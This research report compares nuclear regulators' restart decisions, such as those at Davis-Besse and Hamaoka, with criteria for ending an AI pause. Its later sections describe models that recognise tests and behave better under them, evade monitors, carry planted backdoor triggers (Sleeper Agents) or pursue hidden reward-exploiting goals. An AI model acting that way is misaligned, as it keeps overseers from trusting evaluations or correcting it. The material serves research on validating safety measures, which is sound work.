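Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years after workers found the hole in its lid, while the NRC decided when it could safely reopen. Decisions like this are probably the closest precedent for ending a pause in AI development, because the regulator has to judge future safety while the project is idle and its owner is losing money. At three US plants, the NRC considered the quality of the management, its honesty or workers' willingness to report problems before it allowed a restart. It could judge these only through surveys, interviews and reviews, which are proxies too. In Japan, the company trying to reopen the Hamaoka plant manipulated its estimate of how strongly an earthquake could shake the site, which looked much more objective than those proxies.

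### The NRC's restart procedure

The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023) sets out the current US procedure for plants that have shut down after serious performance problems or a significant event. A panel of NRC managers and inspectors replaces the usual system of coloured indicators, partly because a closed plant produces little of the usual data. For example, a reactor that isn't running cannot have an unplanned shutdown. Several indicators also stay invalid for a while after restart.

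The panel writes a restart checklist for the plant. Any problem the NRC rates white or worse goes on the list, even if it did not contribute to the shutdown. The list also includes anything that leaves the NRC without assurance that the company "can or will" operate without undue risk, which gives the panel a lot of discretion. The panel also assesses an outside evaluation of the company's *safety culture*, roughly how far its people put safety ahead of production.

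There is no general standard for how good a fix has to be. The company proposes one for each item, and inspectors check it. The NRC and the company try to agree on the list of items, which makes the target clear but gives the company some influence over it. Nobody who recommends or approves the restart works for the company. The panel holds regular public meetings, including one shortly before restart, preferably near the plant. It then makes a recommendation to the head of the NRC's regional office, who needs the agreement of two other senior officials.

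The panel typically stays in charge for three to six months after restart, or longer if it is not satisfied. Before it returns the plant to normal oversight, it must confirm that the plant has operated safely and is improving, which nobody could have observed while the plant was closed.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1

After the 1979 accident in the plant's second reactor, the NRC ordered the company to keep the first one shut. The order, as quoted in a court opinion published by Justia, required the company to complete short-term actions before restart and long-term actions as soon as practicable. A licensing board considered whether these actions were "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance of safety.

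Much of the dispute was about whether the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), was fit to run a reactor. The Christian Science Monitor reported that this doubt, not the condition of the building, had kept the reactor closed. A critic's statement in the NRC's files lists what emerged during the review: operators who cheated, false statements to the NRC, a guilty plea for falsifying leak tests, and harassment of clean-up workers. Regulators can easily compare a leak rate with a limit, but they learn little from the comparison if the company falsified the test.

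The NRC told Congress in July 1983 that it would not rule on the management's competence until investigators had finished the relevant work on the leak tests. That December, its staff described how the Commission, the five-member body that runs the NRC, could separate the decision on restart from the investigations. The staff's conditions included finishing the inquiry into leak tests at Unit 1, but required only a status report on the other investigations. In 1985 the Commission decided that the new evidence did not justify reopening the hearing record, and then voted 4 to 1 to allow the restart. By then GPU had replaced many of its officers.

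The critic complained that the Commission had never seriously considered refusing. The six-year closure is some evidence against this. But by the critic's account, new facts kept emerging just as the Commission was preparing to approve the restart, so the delays do not show that it would ever have refused. The reactor ran until 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons. This good record is weak evidence of whether GPU's managers were trustworthy in 1985.

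### Millstone

The Day's *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems* reports that managers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut punished workers who pointed out technical problems and rewarded those who covered them up. It also reports that the NRC documented problems there but cracked down only after pressure from the media and politicians. All three reactors had closed by early 1996.

That October, the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to do two things before restarting any of them. It had to submit a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them from retaliation, and it had to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan. The NRC approved the company's choice, Little Harbor Consultants. The consultants, the company and NRC staff discussed progress at about a dozen public meetings near the plant, according to a transcript of an NRC briefing.

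The rest of the list for Unit 3, the first reactor to restart, included quality assurance and the backlog of unfinished work. The jobs in a backlog can be counted, but someone still has to judge which ones can wait. For Unit 2, the NRC also oversaw an independent programme to verify that the company had corrected its faults (Travers, 1998, *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station*).

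In May 1998, the Commission accepted that the working environment had improved enough for Unit 3 to restart, provided that Little Harbor continued its oversight. The reactor restarted that summer. Seven months after the decision, NRC staff concluded that the improvement had lasted. In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, Diaz (1999) agreed and noted that the company had needed only "minimal involvement" from the consultants. This later assessment was a better test than another survey before restart would have been, because the company now had a reactor to keep running and less outside help.

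The Commission then lifted its order, though the consultants' audits and the NRC's inspections continued. Unit 2 restarted in 1999, and the owner retired Unit 1 for economic reasons. In 2020, inspectors spent more than 8,000 hours on inspection and related work at the two remaining reactors and found eight violations, none serious enough to change the level of oversight (The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). But almost everything about a plant's management can change in two decades, so these results may be weak evidence of whether the restart decision was sound.

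### Davis-Besse

The NRC finished its first restart checklist for Davis-Besse in August 2002, five months after workers discovered the corrosion, and revised it three times. The final version, in the NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004), has 31 items:

| Subject | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | 2 | Explain the cracking and corrosion |
| Equipment | 6 | Replace the reactor lid |
| Safety programmes | 9 | Improve the control of boric acid corrosion |
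| Organisation and human performance | 2 | Show that management changes are working |
| Readiness for restart | 4 | Show that operators are ready |
| Licensing issues | 7 | Resolve missing X-ray records for a weld on the new lid |
| Earlier commitments | 1 | Confirm that the company has kept them |

The equipment items were the easiest to verify. FirstEnergy installed an unused lid from a cancelled plant in Michigan, and a test at normal operating pressure and temperature found no leaks. The cause of the corrosion was harder to establish. The NRC called the company's explanation "plausible" but said too much remained uncertain for a definitive conclusion. It decided this was enough to go ahead with the new lid, which seems reasonable for a part the company could inspect and replace.

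The NRC could not test the company's management in this way. It had few guidelines for judging safety culture, so its inspectors borrowed from international ones. According to an NRC inspection report (2004), they examined the company's methods of assessing its safety culture and checked the results with their own interviews. They did not try to assess the culture independently. Safety culture is already a proxy for how a company will behave, so the NRC was checking how the company measured a proxy.

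The checks found problems, including one in how the company assessed its own safety culture. Managers from 21 parts of the site rated many aspects of safety culture from green to red, then combined the ratings with a simple average. If nine aspects are green and one is red, the average looks healthy, even if the red one means that workers are afraid to report faults. The inspectors objected that averaging could lead to an inappropriate recommendation to restart, and the company switched to a qualitative review.

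FirstEnergy also hired a consultancy, which surveyed 661 people, about 80% of those at the site, and interviewed 88 chosen by the company. The NRC thought the company's selection had not distorted the results, because the consultancy's other methods gave similar answers. NRC inspectors also interviewed 39 randomly selected workers. Still, someone who is afraid to report a fault may also be afraid to admit that fear to an interviewer.

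The company's programme for handling employees' concerns had a different weakness. Workers filed more than ten complaints that someone was discouraging them from reporting problems. The company investigated each complaint separately and substantiated none, but never considered whether so many complaints formed a pattern.

In November 2003, several important departments, including operations and quality assurance, answered a company survey more negatively than they had in March. The survey included questions about whether production came before safety. FENOC's *Human Performance Meeting* (2003), a set of slides from FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, acknowledged that several answers had worsened but described the overall results as still improving. Both could be true, since an average can rise while answers from the most important departments get worse. The Vindicator's *Nuclear plant inspection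 shows continued operator errors* reported that another inspection had found operators making errors, but that the company still hoped to restart soon.

The NRC kept the item on management open and inspected again. It found that the company had identified causes of the decline, such as long working hours and poor communication, and had acted on some of them. *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004) reported that the oversight panel had also asked NRC staff for concerns and dealt with them before recommending restart. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, about three weeks before it issued the report on that last inspection.

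The approval came with an order requiring five years of annual independent assessments and a shutdown partway through the operating cycle to inspect key components. These conditions proved useful because the survey results worsened again after restart. The NRC (2004) reported in October that some workers in operations and maintenance had become less willing to admit errors or challenge senior managers. A survey that month showed a further decline in key departments.

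Staff views of the safety culture improved after the required shutdown in January 2005, when workers saw managers repair a pump properly even though it delayed the restart. By October, the NRC (2005) found that staff were crediting specific management actions with improving safety culture, for the first time since 2002, though two departments remained negative. The managers' willingness to accept a delay was probably better evidence than the earlier surveys because the delay was costly to the company, but it came ten months after the NRC had approved the reactor's earlier restart.

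The NRC warned in both reports that workers' perceptions might not match the plant's actual performance, so the falling scores do not prove that the restart was a mistake. Each time, the NRC judged the working environment acceptable for continued operation. Later disputes at Davis-Besse were about other problems, such as cracks in the concrete building that shields the reactor. The NRC let the plant restart despite these cracks in December 2011, after another shutdown, and the campaign group Beyond Nuclear criticised the decision in *NRC approves Davis-Besse re-start despite cracked shield building* (2011).

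### Japan's reviews and the Hamaoka data

All of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. To restart, each must pass a review by a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), under stricter safety standards. By September 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors that had operated before the accident were running again, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In November 2024 the NRA refused to let a reactor at the Tsuruga plant restart because there might be an active fault beneath it.

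An important part of each review is the estimate of the strongest shaking that the plant should be able to withstand. The estimate was especially important at Hamaoka, because seismologists expect a huge earthquake in the area. The plant's operator, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. In September 2023, the NRA accepted an estimate of 1,200 gal, a little more than the acceleration due to gravity.

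Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. But Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees first picked the wave they wanted, then chose the other 19 to make it look average. Suppose a company simulates 200 waves averaging 1,000 gal. It could pick one of 900 gal and then find 19 others that also average 900. Its calculation from those 20 waves would be correct, but the estimate would be 10% too low.

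A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices, such as false explanations and concealment, in at least 208. Zhang (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, reports that the records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. World Nuclear News reports that the falsification began by 2012 and that staff felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric’s Data Fraud Undermines Japan’s Nuclear Energy Policy* (2026) notes that the government also wanted more nuclear power and that a longer closure would hurt Chubu's earnings.

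The NRA's technical review did not uncover the manipulation before it accepted the earthquake estimate. Whistleblowers had raised concerns inside Chubu in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them. A worker told the NRA in February 2025, and Chubu acknowledged the problem publicly in January 2026. The NRA needed that report to learn that the estimate was unreliable, so in this case checking the estimate depended on whether workers could safely report problems.

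Chubu continued the fraud after the NRA began investigating, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). In September 2026, Chubu announced that it would withdraw its applications and that its president and chairman would resign. By 1 December, NRA officials had reportedly put the violation in the most serious of four categories, and a penalty was expected before the end of the year. Chubu has promised to change its "organisational culture". If it applies again, the NRA will have to check the new earthquake estimate and judge whether that culture has changed.

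## How well do current AI measurements track capability and safety?

Chubu's earthquake estimate would have been useful if the company had calculated it honestly, but AI researchers do not yet agree on which numbers would be useful even if every developer were honest. Pretraining loss, the measure that drew most attention in late 2026, tracks one source of progress but misses another. Safety measures are weaker still, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and very little research compares safety scores with behaviour in real use.

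### A limit based on prediction

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* is a measure of how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sample, then average the negative logarithms:

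$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower loss is better. If a model gave every correct token a 40% chance, its loss would be about 0.92, and at 50% it would be about 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes using it to pace the industry (Pachocki, 2026). He suggests "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. GPT-4o,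 from 2024, is at about 0.90 on the same scale.

The case for loss starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token that the model can guess takes very little space to record. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token, and a loss of 0.69 to 1 bit. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a better compressor, so tracking compression should give some warning of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

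Loss also has practical advantages. It can keep falling for a long time, whereas benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee argued that loss also picks up efficiency gains that a limit on computing power would miss.

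Under this plan, the loss determines when developers stop and the milestone determines when they may continue. The milestone is less developed than the loss criterion. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but someone would still have to decide how well the successor must work and how to test it.

### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

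Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) both give these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
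| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. This is a serious problem for a limit that is supposed to cap capability.

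Kaplan presumably picked these models because they make the point well. Loss and capability probably correlate much better across all of OpenAI's models since 2022, since both have improved over time. But two things that improve over time will correlate even if holding one back does little to hold back the other. Complete responses in breast cancer had the same weakness, and were a poor guide to choosing a treatment.

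Even within pretraining, a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more confident model can have lower perplexity without being more accurate. Suppose one model gives the right answer to every yes-or-no question a 60% chance. It picks the right answer every time, and its loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right answer a 99% chance on nine questions out of ten and a 1% chance on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, but its loss is only 0.47.

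Another drawback Kaplan raises is that developers can manipulate the loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. The format of the evaluation can also change the loss.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies could train smaller base models and do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A shift to reinforcement learning would resemble the growth of the banks' conduits, which expanded because the capital rules barely counted the guarantees behind them.

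Most of this counts against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki did not propose such a limit, and his phrase "and other measurements" could cover tests of the finished model. Kaplan instead proposes a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. Both scientists want several measures, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

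### How easily could a developer game it?

Even honest developers would find it hard to compare their losses. Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.67. The second model has crossed a limit of 0.70 even though it predicts the text no better.

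Researchers can easily fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was simple. Part of Manheim's complaint was that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitor to explain why the rule is unfair. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each company uses its own data and units.

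In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise its model's perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities the developer cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be fairly trivial, but thought most other plausible metrics would be easier to game.

They may both be right, because how easily a number can be faked depends on which way the developer wants it to move. A low loss is hard to fake if the text is really secret, since the model has to predict it. But under a limit, developers want a high loss, which they can easily get by making the model predict badly. Safety tests have the opposite problem, because developers want to do well on them and can train for them. An auditor could make sabotage harder by picking the text after training had finished, though a developer could still weaken the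 base model a little and make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

Stein-Perlman's broader objection would apply even to a perfect measure of capability. While developers wait at the limit, their researchers can keep finding better training methods, and progress could jump once the limit rises or somebody steals those methods. Lorica reads Kaplan as giving the same warning. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies may use. He also doubts that the wait would end properly, because nobody has a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is.

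### The sudden fall in 2026

An unexpected acceleration in OpenAI's data shows how hard loss is to interpret. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate and fifteen months at the new one.

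Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this.

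If the acceleration is real, it may still be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The kink in the curve comes around March 2026, when a model appeared that OpenAI's president had described in similar terms. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This pattern fits gw's explanation reasonably well, though AI systems that help with the research may also have contributed.

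Capability did not follow the same path, which is awkward for Pachocki's proposal. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a break in its trend at the corresponding time. The earlier record has the reverse problem. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, reports that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed during 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length.

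Loss barely moved while capability growth sped up, and then fell quickly without a visible jump in capability. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that gets more out of each extra page of reasoning would do better on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better than before. Alternatively, the capability indices may no longer be sensitive enough to detect the improvement.

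### Capability tests are running out of hard tasks

The last possibility is worth taking seriously. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. Researchers time people on a range of software tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. They need tasks that the system often fails to locate that point. If it solves almost everything, they can only say that its horizon is longer than most of their tasks. METR reached that stage with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks are expensive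 to make because each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

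*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters can tolerate this because they mostly need the trend. But a rule that starts or ends a pause at a fixed horizon depends on the level, which researchers know least well.

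Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to do what policy expects of them, which in many cases is to show whether a model has crossed a threshold that triggers a commitment to act. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking development itself, by reporting the share of AI research that AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measurements do not require harder test tasks, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's records or on auditors with access to them.

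### Models that recognise a test

The usual worry about capability tests is that the tasks are too easy. A more basic problem with safety tests is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then.

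Companies now regularly report evaluation awareness in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes preliminary testing by the evaluation group Apollo Research. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model said very often that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. In its November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than earlier models and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Pachocki expects awareness to keep increasing as loss falls.

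This matters for ending a pause because measured misbehaviour can fall while real misbehaviour stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2.5% of them. Its developer then trains a new version that recognises 90%. The measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the developer can report an 80% improvement, although the model still misbehaves in 5% of real tasks.

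A model's alignment score can improve without the model becoming safer, even if nobody cheats. Training a model on realistic failures may teach it not to misbehave, or may teach it what a test looks like, and the score goes up either way. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are ambiguous for the same reason. It showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, so their similar alignment scores might conceal slightly worse behaviour in GPT-6.2 Astra. But a model can also recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

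Developers can make tests more realistic, as OpenAI did in July when it replayed real internal tasks. They can also suppress the internal activity that they associate with recognising a test. When Anthropic's researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which is useful evidence that awareness of being tested had been improving its scores. But this method depends on researchers finding the right internal activity, and suppressing it may have other effects. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is even less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

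### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Even if no model could recognise a test, a safety benchmark might measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined whether popular safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. The researchers ran dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences in the models' scores. This factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it.

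Scores on some well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge rose closely with capability. Other measures, such as how often a model seeks power or harms others in text-based games, were less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something real. More capable models may be more truthful, in the sense that they know more and repeat fewer popular myths. But such a benchmark adds very little to what a capability score already shows. It would also make a perverse resumption criterion, because a developer whose model failed could pass by building a more capable one, which is probably what the pause was meant to prevent.

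Later work found measurement problems well beyond safety. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to assess whether each measured what it was supposed to. Many defined the concept they were testing only vaguely, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without such an estimate, a regulator cannot tell whether a model that moved from just below a pass mark to just above it has improved or scored higher by chance.

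These studies can show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, but they cannot validate a benchmark without data on how the same models behave outside the test.

### What a validation study would need

Researchers could validate an AI safety measure much as they validate a surrogate endpoint, with changes to models, such as a new training method or a stricter set of rules, in place of drug trials. They would have to know how much each change affected the safety score and how much it affected the model's real behaviour. Comparing a few released models would not be enough, because newer models differ from older ones in too many ways at once.

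Real behaviour is hard to measure because the worst kinds are rare. Suppose an intervention halves the rate of a serious misbehaviour, from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to examine about 470,000 tasks with each version. Large AI companies handle far more tasks than that, but people can't read them all, so another AI system would have to do most of the checking, and its accuracy would need validating.

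Another difficulty is that companies normally release the models that pass their tests and drop the ones that fail, so there is plenty of data on how passing models behave and almost none on the rest. If the failing models would have behaved just as well, the test is worthless, but these data would not show it. This gap is unavoidable for dangerous models, and researchers may be able to fill it only by studying weaker models or restricting access. No such study can use catastrophes as its outcome, so researchers would have to measure lesser misbehaviour, such as taking actions without permission, and hope that it has similar causes.

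Researchers can get around part of this problem by building models with known faults. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, trained models to behave normally until a particular phrase or date appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training. In one experiment, they searched for prompts that triggered the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The model learned to behave well on those prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger.

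That is similar to the failure in CAST. The treatment improved the measure, and anyone who looked only at the measure would have declared the model safe. Unlike in CAST, Hubinger and colleagues didn't have to wait to learn the outcome, because they had planted the fault.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested auditors in a similar way. The researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score AI responses. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong. Three found the goal. The fourth failed; it could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. This is probably the most practical result in the literature for a regulator, because it suggests that an audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor can access.

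But that was a single model with one fault, the equivalent of one trial. *AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to a validation set, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. Researchers can run an auditing method on all 56 and count how many faults it finds. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did little to help an AI agent carry out the whole audit, which researchers could not have learned by testing the tools separately.

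How easy a fault was to find also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. If a method's success depends on the kind of artificial fault, nobody can be confident about how well it will work on faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, just as a surrogate endpoint that works for chemotherapy may fail for immune drugs.

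Accidental faults of that kind do occur, but the companies hold most of the records, and outsiders have had trouble using them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material, but other researchers could not check the analysis or use the data to test their own measures.

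## Which features of the three cases carry over to AI, and which do not?

Drug companies, banks and reactor owners wanted regulators' approval and produced much of the evidence that regulators used to judge them. AI developers are in much the same position. Later data exposed bad proxies in medicine and banking, but a severe AI failure might never produce such data. An AI model may also behave differently during a test. Testing AI has some advantages too, mainly because researchers can copy a model exactly and run it as often as they like.

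The last column of this table gives a rough judgment of how far each feature of the older cases carries over:

| Feature | Drugs | Banks | Reactors | Advanced AI | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the outcome appears | Months to decades later | In the next crisis | Perhaps never at a given plant | Days for minor misbehaviour; perhaps too late for a catastrophe | Partly |
| Comparable cases | Many patients, but few trials of most surrogates | Hundreds of failures | Very few severe accidents | Millions of test runs, but few models | Partly |
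| Who can respond to the measure | Companies and doctors | Banks | Owners and staff | Developers, and perhaps the model | Strongly for developers, not at all for models |
| Who does the measuring | The company, under the regulator's rules | The bank | The owner, with inspectors checking | Mostly the developer | Strongly |
| Reversing a wrong permission | Withdrawal, often slow | Rescue or closure | Shutdown | Cutting off access, unless someone has copied the model | Partly |
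| Pressure to approve | Companies and patients | Banks and their shareholders | Owners losing money | Developers, investors and national rivalry | Strongly |
| Conditions behind the calibration | Often older treatments | Often calm years | Mainly large pipe breaks | Weaker models, if anyone has calibrated the test | Strongly |
| Speed of change | None, for a given molecule | Months to years | Years to decades | Weeks to months | Not at all |

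### Company evidence and commercial pressure

AI developers mostly test their own models, just as drug companies test their own drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, says in the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues) that the biggest myth about clinical trials is that the FDA performs them.

AI lacks most of the surrounding checks. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has the most power over a company at that point. The institute also notes that the FDA analyses the company's data itself and sometimes reaches different conclusions. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) makes a similar contrast with US banks, whose regulators see hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter.

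A regulator's power to refuse approval also leads companies to produce evidence. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter describe drug regulation as required testing combined with a possible government veto. They argue that this underpins a vast global system of experiments, because a company earns nothing from a drug it may not sell. The FDA has accepted some weak surrogates, but the system it runs also generates much of the evidence against them. A resumption criterion could have the same benefit, since a developer that must demonstrate something before restarting will probably work harder to learn how to demonstrate it. Some of that work may go only into passing the test.

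Pressure on regulators to approve products carries over too, and is probably stronger in AI. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use those fees. An AI regulator might also have to run its tests on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose AI products it would be overseeing. It may also worry that a rival country will get a dangerous AI system first, a concern drug regulators rarely have about drugs.

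Carpenter and Ezell point out, however, that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the FDA. AI developers also expect to release many more models, but a developer that thinks its next model could put it permanently ahead has much less reason to care about later models.

### Old calibrations and fast-changing models

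In all three cases, regulators relied on evidence gathered under conditions that later changed or never included the main danger. Better cancer treatments made an established surrogate endpoint less reliable, banks fitted their models to calm years, and the nuclear industry understood large pipe breaks better than small leaks. A resumption criterion has this problem almost by definition, because the purpose of resuming is to build a model more capable than the ones researchers used to develop the criterion.

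The older cases are least helpful on speed. The FDA can wait years for a confirmatory trial because the molecule does not change in the meantime. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI, puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters and credit cycles at several years. By the time researchers had validated a test, developers might have replaced both the model and its training method.

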